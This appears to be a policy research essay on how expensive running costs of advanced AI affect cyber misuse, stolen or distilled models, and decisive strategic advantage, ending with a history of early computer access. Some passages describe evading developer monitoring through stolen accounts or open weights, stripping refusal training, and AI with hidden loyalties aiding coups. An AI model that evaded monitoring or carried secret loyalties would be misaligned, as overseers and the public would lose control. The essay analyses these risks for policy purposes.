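Even the long attempts were cheap. At AISI's limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid up to $20 for most of its hard exercises and nearly $100 for a few. An individual could easily afford one such attempt, and a criminal group could afford thousands.

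Larger budgets don't necessarily make each success cheaper. To show what evaluators could miss, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the cost is proportional to tokens, at $10 for 50 million, the short attempt costs 40 cents and the long one $10. The average cost per success is then

- $0.40 / 0.05 = $8 with the small budget
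- $10 / 0.30 ≈ $33 with the large one

A criminal who doesn't care which target they hit would do better with short attempts, while one who wants a particular target may have to pay for long ones. McFadyen and colleagues make a related distinction between results at high budgets, which show what well-funded users could do, and results at low budgets, which show how accessible misuse is to everyone else.

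Running costs rise quickly with the length of the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a pattern AISI found across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a human expert a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. Going from an hour's work to a 40-hour week multiplies the human's time by 40 and the agent's tokens by about a thousand.

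How much running costs hinder misuse depends on the price per token. In July 2026, AISI priced a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $850, and several billion would cost several thousand dollars, about as much as a week of a software engineer's time. A wealthy individual could pay that once, but an attacker who wanted to spend that much every day would need a large budget.

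These costs are easy to overestimate. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains that an early estimate put one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview at $12,500. That estimate priced every token at the model's output rate of $125 per million. But an agent on a long task mostly rereads text it has already seen, which usually costs far less, so the real bill was probably much lower.

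### Open models are cheaper but less capable

Those prices are for closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also tested them on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

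| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token attempt | Result on the short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 | Near the best at their release |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |

The open models were also much cheaper on individual tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use advertised prices, and the tasks were probably among the easier ones. Still, V4-Pro did them for about 1/45 of the price only five months after Opus 4.5 came out.

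On the simulated network, limited ability held the open models back more than cost did. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. Spending another $46 on the attempt would probably not have helped GLM-5.2 much, but a better model might have got further for the same money.

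McFadyen and colleagues found a similar difference among closed models on this network. Three of the five were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, leveled off early, probably because it wasn't capable enough to go further. Mythos Preview leveled off after completing most of the attack. A large budget is therefore most useful to an attacker who already has a fairly capable model, which limits Ord's suggestion that heavy spending can bring more models up to a dangerous level.

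The test network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks on well-protected targets would be harder. But AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, and the models' safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. Anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. That gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the model's advantage may already be disappearing. According to Crosley, Anthropic has reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks about as often as Mythos Preview on one public benchmark.

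Closed models have improved too. On December 1, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model by the spring or summer of 2027.

### Real attacks and stolen accounts

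*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, late September 2026) said that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. People had used automated hacking software, much of it originally meant for testing defenses, to attack organizations in several sectors.

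Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC linked the lower cost of these attacks to combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a model, and an illegal reseller sells access to it without the developer's authorization. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools.

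So running costs had not kept these attackers out, but the attacks are weaker evidence about expensive models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The tools added speed, persistence and volume, but the agency said they gave the attackers no ability a typical attacker lacked. Basic security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. If a human-level system cost thousands of dollars an hour, the same attackers might keep using cheap models, which are good enough for this kind of work.

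Defenders' spending also shows how little sustained hacking work can cost. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of a trial with frontier models, reports that a month's search for weaknesses across nine government organizations used £13,000 of tokens, or about £1,400 per organization. An attacker without the defenders' inside access might have to spend more, but a criminal group could afford work on that scale.

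A stolen account removes even that expense. An attacker who gets a company's access key can run requests on the company's bill until someone notices or the account reaches its spending limit. An account with a $10,000 monthly limit would cover about 117 attempts at $85 each. A reseller with many such accounts can charge less than the developer does and still make a profit.

An attacker who steals an AI account avoids the running costs, but the developer still runs the model and can scan the requests, block some of them and shut the account. An attacker who runs open weights escapes this monitoring but has to pay for the chips. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones for this reason. An attacker who stole a cloud computing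 account could run open weights on chips the victim pays for, and so avoid both the monitoring and the bill for a while.

Theft of this kind works best for short projects. If a human-level system needed 1,000 chips per instance, an hour's use at cost would add $2,000 to the victim's bill, and a month of continuous use would add more than $1.4 million, which most customers would notice. When capacity is short, the provider may also be unable to supply the chips, whatever the account's spending limit.

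### Making a cheaper copy

An attacker who has the weights of an expensive model and expects to use it many times can try to distill it into a cheaper one. If distillation costs D, the original costs c per task and the copy costs s, distillation saves money once the number of tasks exceeds

D / (c − s)

Suppose an attacker spends $1 million to make a copy of a model that does a task for $2 instead of $100. The attacker breaks even after about 10,200 tasks. Making the copy makes no sense for someone planning one attack, but a state or a large criminal operation might reach that number quickly.

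A company or state can distill a closed model without stealing its weights by buying large numbers of its answers, possibly through resold accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Stolen weights would make distillation easier, because the thief could record all of the model's reasoning, which developers often hide from customers, and no classifier would interrupt the process.

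Only one person or group also has to pay for the distillation. If they publish the smaller model, everyone else gets it free, including individuals who could never have afforded to run the original. Epoch AI found distilled models more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so a distilled model may still fail at the long, unfamiliar tasks that make an expensive system dangerous. That weakness might not matter for routine attacks on badly protected targets.

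### Who could pay, and how soon

The protection a high running cost provides depends on the attacker's budget and how much work the attack needs. Suppose a human-level system costs $10,000 an hour, as in Ord's interview example, and someone has its weights. A dangerous project that takes 100 hours of the system's work would cost $1 million, while a campaign that runs 1,000 instances around the clock for a year would cost $87.6 billion. The table shows how long each attacker would have to wait if prices fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The budgets are illustrative.

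| Attacker and budget | One 100-hour project | 1,000 instances for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, $6,000 | 2.2 to 3.2 years | 7.2 to 10.2 years |
| Criminal group, $600,000 | 3 to 4 months | 5.2 to 7.4 years |
| State agency, $600 million | No wait | 2.2 to 3.1 years |

For individuals, the cost could be an obstacle even to a single act. A delay of two or three years would give governments time to strengthen defenses. A lone attacker is also less likely than a state to have stolen weights or to know how to run them. But this protection could fail suddenly if the attacker gets a stolen account or downloads a distilled copy, and a rich individual might not have to wait.

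Criminal groups can pay for a single project almost immediately, and can spend the earnings from a profitable one on more computing. If one attempt in 1,000 brings in $100,000, each attempt is worth making if it costs less than $100. A system that cost $10,000 an hour would therefore be useful at first mainly against the richest targets. A group that attacks thousands of small businesses would wait for the price to fall or use something cheaper, as the attackers in the NCSC's report did. Cheap tools are already very useful to attackers. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic's records suggest that AI has let attackers with little skill work at the level of much more capable ones.

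Running costs provide essentially no protection against a single grave act by a state. A state could run a stolen system for 100 hours for less than the price of many ordinary weapons. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports an NCSC assessment that only "highly capable state actors" will be able to build their own AI models for hacking, while most other attackers will rely on existing ones. Stolen weights could let a less advanced state use such a model without building it.

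Sustained use is harder for states because money may not be enough. If each of the 1,000 instances needed 1,000 chips, the campaign would take a million chips, about 12 times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger. A state without large data centers could run a handful of instances at home, but if it rented the rest abroad, a cloud company or a foreign government might notice and cut it off. Ord's original claim seems most convincing here, since a government that stole the weights of a model that is very expensive to run still couldn't use it across its economy or armed forces.

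The waits in the table start when the capability first exists, and they apply in full only to someone who steals the weights that day. Everyone else also has to wait for an open model to catch up. The price falls during that time, so the two delays overlap and the total wait is the longer of the two. A criminal group planning one project would wait four to seven months for a comparable open model. By then it could already afford the computing, so the running cost would add no delay. An individual would have to wait a year or more after the open model came out before the price fell far enough.

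The price could also fall much faster or slower. V4-Pro's low cost shows that some hacking abilities become dozens of times cheaper within months. But if algorithms stopped improving and better chips alone lowered the price by a factor of 1.4 a year, the individual would wait about 15 years to afford the 100-hour project. A criminal group could afford it after about a year and a half, and a state agency could afford it immediately.

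## Whether a few expensive instances could give a decisive advantage

A state that stole a model that was very expensive to run could run only a handful of instances at home, and even the model's developer might run only a few thousand. Yet some people expect the first owner of human-level AI to gain much more than a head start. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination." *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), from the research organization RAND, compares this idea with the skeptics' view that rivals usually imitate a new technology before anyone gets that far ahead.

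Most leads fall far short of a decisive advantage. A bank with better forecasts may earn more for a year, and an army with better drones may win a campaign, but others can copy both. Even a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology may not be decisive. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but in 1947 it had only about a dozen. It didn't try to rule the world with them, and it might well have failed if it had.

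### How much work 1,000 instances can do

The case for a decisive advantage usually assumes a huge number of AI workers. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He expected that the computers used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

If human-level AI is expensive to run, there might be only thousands of instances. Suppose an instance costs $1,000 an hour and works at human speed. It can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour week. The table shows what different numbers of instances could do in a year.

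| Instances | Speed | Work-years per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Human | 4,200 | $8.76 billion |
| 10,000 | Human | 42,000 | $87.6 billion |
| 1 million | Human | 4.2 million | $8.76 trillion |
| 1 million | 10 times human | 42 million | At least $8.76 trillion |

The last row, a million instances, is the low end of what Amodei expected and is 10,000 times as much work as the first row. Running that many would be impossible at this cost. At $2 per chip-hour, an instance that costs $1,000 an hour needs 500 chips. A million instances would therefore need 500 million chips, about 25 times all the AI capacity sold by the end of 2025.

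A fleet of 1,000 instances would do about as much work as 4,200 experts, or a medium-sized research institution. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, employs more than 15,000 people. The CIA had about 21,500 employees in 2013, according to leaked budget documents. An extra 4,200 experts could transform a small country's civil service, but they would be a modest addition for the United States or China.

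The 1,000 instances would also cost far more than human staff. If a skilled researcher costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, 4,200 of them cost about $1.05 billion, an eighth of the price of the AI. Many companies and governments already employ more than 4,200 people without gaining a decisive advantage, so 1,000 instances that merely matched good human staff would not give their owner one either.

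AI instances might be better than the same number of people in some ways. An instance could combine knowledge from many fields, and the owner could copy whichever one had made the most progress. A small group could run a secret project without hiring thousands of people who might talk about it. If the system worked at ten times human speed, it could finish a decade of one person's thinking in a year, which ten people couldn't do if each step depended on the last. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so 1,000 of them may explore fewer ideas than 1,000 people would.

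### Results that are expensive to find and cheap to reuse

A few instances could still matter a great deal if they found something that their owner could use again and again. If finding a result costs F and each use costs r, then n uses cost

F + n × r

Running 1,000 instances for a month costs about $730 million. Suppose they find a way to break a widely used cipher, and each break then takes $100 of ordinary computing. If the method is used on a million targets, the total comes to $830 per target. Spreading the initial cost over many uses is also what made a handful of wartime codebreaking machines valuable.

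A weapon design also costs little to copy, but each weapon still has to be built. If the same month of work produces a better missile that costs $1 million to build, 10,000 missiles cost $10 billion, and the design accounts for about 7 percent of the total. The owner needs factories, materials and trained crews as much as it needs the AI. Some weapons need much less industry, which is why people worry more about a dangerous biological design than about a better tank.

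A small example of an AI finding a reusable attack already exists. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a method for signing digital messages meant to resist future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering adopting it. The model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

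Once the attack existed, repeating it was easy. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and that anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys and forges signatures. At $1,000 an hour, 60 hours of one instance's work would cost $60,000, which a university department could afford. The real cost could have been higher if many instances worked at once.

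The other attack was on AES, a widely used cipher, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. It was a subtle improvement in speed, and the blog post notes that experts have much more trouble checking such claims. An owner of 1,000 instances might therefore have plenty of promising results but too few people to tell which were right. Neither attack affected systems in use.

A secret result also loses its value when someone else finds it. Suppose each of k rivals has a chance q of finding it in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that it is still secret after m months is

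(1 − q)^(k × m)

If each of two rivals has a 10 percent chance of learning the secret each month, it has a 28 percent chance of lasting six months. With five rivals, the chance is about 4 percent. Using the secret makes early discovery more likely, because victims may work out what happened.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced a much more serious discovery in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

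US agencies had made the discoveries public three days earlier, on December 2. They said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but that these weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

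The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies didn't name the vulnerable algorithms or publish their methods. On December 3, experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security researcher Soghoian (2026), collects guesses from others who suspected something close to it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken," but he noted that cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should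 be, even if the attack is still too slow to use.

If the discovery had been a practical attack and one government had kept it secret, that government could have read a large amount of private traffic and perhaps forged the signatures that computers use to check software updates. That would have been an enormous advantage for an intelligence agency, but well short of world domination. The government would still have had to analyze what it read and act on it, and every visible action would have risked revealing the secret.

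A government may even have been in this position already. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to be the largest US employer of mathematicians, knew about the weaknesses before the AI companies did. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If it did, a large human staff had already found what the AI found, and the knowledge had not given the government a decisive advantage.

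The announcement is weak evidence about expensive AI, because neither company revealed how much computing the discoveries took. Many laboratories could soon repeat them if they took a few hours of one model's time, but fewer could if they took months on a large part of a company's chips. The announcement does show that a developer can find something of great strategic value with a model that nobody else can use.

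The US government was the first outsider to benefit, and it may want to stay first. The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. The agency may also require security clearances for sensitive research, which could cut foreign cryptographers off from their own work. It was unclear whether these proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

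At the NSA's request, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI research on cryptography. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working during that time, the American lead in this field shrank by about two-thirds. Soghoian told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He seems right about the long run, but an agency would still find it very valuable to read its rivals' messages for only three months.

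### How long one laboratory stays ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose how far apart in time their discoveries were, but another result from that autumn suggests that the gap can be small. It concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to determine whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

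OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026, that its AI had disproved the hypothesis (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own disproof, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16. Samoilova (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that the companies had reached the result independently.

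The one-day gap between the announcements exaggerates how close the two laboratories were, since companies choose when to publish and have good reason to hurry after a rival's announcement. Still, each laboratory had solved the same famous problem within, at most, weeks of the other's announcement. A company that got such a result first would probably not be alone with it for a year.

These cases may also overstate how quickly rivals catch up, because a company that believes it alone has a discovery is more likely to keep it secret.

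In a 90-day lead, 1,000 instances could do about 1,000 years of human work for $2.16 billion. That is enough for a large research project, but to gain a decisive advantage, the owner would also have to turn the results into power before the lead ended. This might be possible if the project found a way into an enemy's computer networks, but it would be very hard if the project designed a new aircraft.

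A rival whose AI catches up in ability may still have far fewer chips, as China does. That gap could last for years and would matter a great deal for running an economy. It matters less for finding a flaw in a cipher, because a rival running fewer instances may eventually find the same flaw.

### When a lead becomes lasting economic dominance

A lead could also become permanent without a single breakthrough if the leader's economy kept growing faster. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning the leader is so far ahead that no policy would let its rival catch up within a useful time. He leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military control.

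His model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (Q), how widely they use it (D) and how much hardware they have to run it (H). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal. The leader gets a head start of between 3 and 24 months. After it fades, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

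- change in Q = a × Q + β × D
- change in D = ρ × Q + d × D
- change in H = μ × Y + h × H

Y is the gap in income per person. The numbers a, d and h are negative when leads tend to shrink, for example because rivals copy each other's technology. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, ρ measures how much improving the AI widens its use, and μ measures how much of an income lead the bloc spends on more hardware.

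With plenty of hardware and a negative a, the lead keeps growing if

β × ρ > a × d

When hardware is short, a bloc learns only from the AI it can actually run, so H replaces D in the first line. If capital also moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, the lead then grows if

β × μ > a × (h + μ)

In one of Sytsma's examples, a, d and h are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The lead would grow with plenty of hardware, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but shrink in a shortage, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. A high running cost makes a shortage more likely, so it could prevent a temporary lead from becoming permanent.

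In another example, the leader learns much more from use and puts more of its income into hardware, so its lead grows despite the shortage. The shortage then protects the leader because the poorer bloc can't afford to build as much hardware.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The lead tended to close in about 21 percent of the runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was growing more slowly. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead closed. When capital moved fast, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a 3-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month one.

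These percentages are not probabilities, since nobody knows how likely the different values are. Most of the extreme outcomes depend on the assumption that a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing, which is the case when a is positive. It was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma let a vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in roughly 2,500 runs overall. On that estimate, about 78 percent of the runs with a positive a reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

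The same assumption determines whether the follower can respond. Sytsma tested a policy that restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its AI progress once its income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, the policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases where *a* was negative, but in only 6 percent of those where it was positive. Starting the policy earlier helped in both groups.

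Even when AI progress fed on itself, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open in the model. That is much longer than the two or three years that a high price might keep most buyers out, so the leader would have to stay ahead through many generations of AI. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human workers completely. A fleet of 1,000 instances would add the equivalent of less than 0.003 percent to a workforce of 160 million. Its own output could not make an economy grow much faster, so it would have to speed up growth by improving the next AI or making AI cheaper to run.

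### Power over an economy or a government

Exclusive access might also bring economic power short of world domination. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how a few AI companies could come to control much of the world economy. He considers this unlikely but catastrophic, and it depends on advanced AI continuing to require a lot of capital and secret knowledge.

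In his account, governments want economic growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies special legal treatment. This helps the companies buy up firms in industries such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters for national security, the companies then become partners of the state. They could harm a company or a whole country by refusing access to AI it depends on, much as a national strike could.

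Carvalho also fears that elites would stop supporting schools, welfare and democracy once they no longer needed workers or soldiers. A high running cost would provide some protection against this. If an hour of AI work costs $1,000, employers still need nearly all of their staff, who can still strike, quit or vote. A threat to cut off access is also weaker when few people could afford it anyway.

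AI that is expensive to develop but cheap to run is more dangerous. The development cost keeps competitors out, while the low running cost lets the owner run enough instances to replace large numbers of people. A developer could get such a system by secretly distilling an expensive one into a cheap one.

Seizing power in one country might take far fewer instances than running its economy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three main risk factors. The others are AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, and systems with secret loyalties that inspectors can't detect. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many officers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn others. A small group that used AI to do these people's work could seize power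 with fewer of them.

A thousand instances could plan a coup, search for weaknesses in government networks and write propaganda, but they couldn't patrol a capital city. The plotters would still need soldiers or many armed robots, so the main danger from a small fleet is that it would help people who already command some forces.

Forethought's proposed safeguards include sharing powerful AI among several independent institutions, so that each can check the others. High running costs make that harder. Running fifty instances around the clock at $1,000 an hour each would cost $438 million a year, more than half the annual budget of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for the US Congress. Defense agencies could easily pay for fifty instances. Unless a legislature set aside money and capacity for its own use, the best AI would go mostly to the part of the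 government that the legislature is supposed to oversee.

### Who would gain first

The developer would probably gain first, followed by its government and then by large firms with problems that are very valuable to solve. How much each gained would depend on the field.

In finance, a small improvement can be worth a lot of money immediately, because nothing has to be manufactured first. A fund that manages $50 billion and raises its annual return by one percentage point earns an extra $500 million a year, enough to run 57 instances nonstop at $1,000 an hour each. Early knowledge of what an AI has discovered may be worth even more than its forecasts. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December 2 announcement, so anyone who knew in November could have profited by betting against it, although this might have been illegal. But a fund's own trades move prices against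 it, and competitors soon notice and copy a profitable strategy. A few funds would probably become very rich without gaining control of the wider economy.

Research gains would come first in mathematics and software, where an AI can often check its own work and needs no laboratory. For AI developers, the most valuable research is on AI itself, although the instances would need the same chips as the experiments. In medicine, a system might design a promising drug in a week, but testing its safety in people would still take years, so a drug company with 1,000 instances could have more candidates than it could ever test.

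A small number of instances could do the most harm to an unprepared opponent by hacking. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it said only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Those testers, and any government with similar access, can find weaknesses before ordinary attackers do.

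In cybersecurity, slow institutions hold back the defender more than the attacker. An attacker can use a new weakness the same day, while a hospital may need months to replace a vulnerable system. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organizations have fewer engineers than these companies. Soghoian warns that rushing the change could bring down important systems.

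Rich attackers may not keep their advantage for long. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies expected AI to make sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible. A state with exclusive use of an expensive system would therefore have the best chance of a major success early, before its targets improved their defenses and others got similar tools.

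Conventional war would change more slowly. An army could use a few hundred instances to analyze intelligence and plan supply routes. If it also broke the enemy's codes, it might win battles it would otherwise have lost. But a better drone design doesn't make a factory produce more drones, and officers have to trust a plan before they act on it. A country with more shells, ships and trained soldiers could still defeat one with better intelligence and planning.

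Nuclear weapons make a decisive military advantage even harder to gain. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can threaten to retaliate even if its economy is far behind and its enemy intercepts its communications. The AI's owner could dominate such a country only by finding nearly all of its submarines at once, blocking their orders, or shooting down their missiles. A thousand instances might improve the search, but a navy would still need sensors and ships to carry it out.

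## Who had access to early computers and supercomputers

The first large electronic computers were expensive and did some mental work far faster than people, and for years hardly anyone outside government could use them. They are an imperfect precedent for human-level AI because they could do calculations but not most of a skilled person's job. Still, records show who got them, often what they paid, and how long others waited.

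### Machines built for the war

British Post Office engineers delivered the first Colossus to the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in January 1944, and ten were working by the end of the war. Colossus helped find the settings of the Lorenz cipher machine, which the German army used for messages between its headquarters. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) reports that the first Colossus handled about 15 messages a day, while each of the partly mechanical machines before it handled one a day.

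Scarce staff and parts were a bigger obstacle than money to building more Colossus machines. Winston Churchill's chief military adviser promised the engineers whatever staff and materials they needed, when the Post Office had lost 8,500 of its 42,000 engineers to conscription. This gave the work priority over other projects, much as a rated order would today. Secrecy kept everyone else from using the machines. The public didn't learn that Colossus existed until 1975, according to IEEE Spectrum's *UK Colossus Mark I First Started Cracking Wartime Codes 76 Years Ago*.

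The US government could have had a Colossus but turned it down. The computer's circuits matched the wheels of the German Lorenz cipher machine, so it was of little use once Germany surrendered. The Americans preferred one of the older, slower machines, which could compare any two streams of text.

The US Army paid for ENIAC, a more general computer at the University of Pennsylvania. The first contract was for $61,700, but the final cost was $486,804.22 (U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, 1961). The Army wanted it to calculate artillery tables, but the war ended before it was ready. Its first job, in December 1945, was a secret calculation for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, probably for the hydrogen bomb (APS's *December 1945*).

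ENIAC was expensive to buy but cheap compared with the labor it could replace. When the Army unveiled it in February 1946, a newspaper reported that it had solved in two hours a problem that would have kept 100 trained men busy for a year. If each man earned $2,500 a year, their wages would have come to $250,000, more than half the price of the machine. Many organizations would have paid for two hours on ENIAC, but there was only one and the Army decided who used it, so everyone else had to build their own computer or do without.

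The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton shared the design of its computer, and six other institutions built their own versions, according to *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*. They were the University of Illinois, the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, the research organization RAND, and the laboratories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The free design mainly helped institutions that already had engineers and government money, much as open weights mainly help people with enough chips.

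### The first computers for sale or rent

Remington Rand delivered its first UNIVAC I to the Census Bureau in 1951. The next five went to the Air Force, the Army, the Navy and two sites of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program. The company eventually built 46, at more than $1 million each. General Electric was among the first businesses to buy one.

IBM rented out its first large electronic computer, the 701, instead of selling it. *IBM 701 Electronic Data Processing Machine* cites a 1953 price of $15,000 a month for one 40-hour shift a week, or $20,000 for two shifts. At one shift, or about 173 hours a month, an hour cost about $87, roughly $1,000 in today's money. A year's rent for one shift was about as much as 40 typical American families earned in a year.

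Users had to pay for staff as well as rent. Seidel writes in *From Mars to Minerva* that between 1953 and 1956, Los Alamos employed 46 programmers and operators for its two 701s and three newer IBM computers, and IBM supplied 15 more people to maintain them. According to a note in the NSA's files, several other organizations planning to rent a 701 were hiring large staffs to write the code.

IBM made 19 of these machines, and 16 went to defense and aerospace. Aircraft companies had eight, counting United Aircraft, which made engines and helicopters. (The Computer History Museum counts seven.) Los Alamos had two. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, the NSA, two Navy sites, RAND and General Electric's jet engine plant had one each. The other three went to General Motors, the Weather Bureau and IBM's headquarters.

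This share probably exaggerates the effect of price. IBM developed the 701 during the Korean War as a "Defense Calculator" and promised in its press release that the machine would help technicians on "vital defense projects," according to IBM. A bank might have afforded the rent but had little use for a machine designed for engineering calculations. When IBM brought out the 702 for office work, Bank of America and Ford were among the customers.

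### Weapons laboratories and the fastest machines

Manufacturers often needed a weapons laboratory as a customer before they could build the next generation of computers. In 1955 Livermore ordered a computer called LARC from Remington Rand. IBM, which had lost that contract, offered to build Los Alamos a faster one called Stretch. IBM's project manager later testified that the company had wanted "an organization which could afford the new technology" and that he didn't remember considering anyone else who could afford it.

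Stretch was slower than IBM had promised, and the company cut the price from $13.5 million to $7.8 million. Seidel lists six other users: the British and French atomic energy agencies, a naval weapons site, the NSA, the defense contractor MITRE and the Weather Bureau, which was the only one of the six that worked mainly on civilian problems.

Access to the Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, followed the same pattern. Los Alamos got the first one in 1976. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado was the first to buy one, for about $8.9 million.

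By 1982 ownership was broader. That year a government panel chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax studied the country's supercomputers. An inventory appended to its report lists 42 machines of roughly the Cray-1's class in the United States, including some on order. The table groups them by owner and compares them with the 701s.

| Owner | IBM 701s, 1953–55 | US supercomputers, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
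| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 3 | 11 |
| Other military and intelligence | 4 | 6 |
| Aerospace companies | 9 | 1 |
| Civilian government research | 1 | 9 |
| Other companies, for their own use | 2 | 8 |
| Commercial time-sharing | 0 | 3 |
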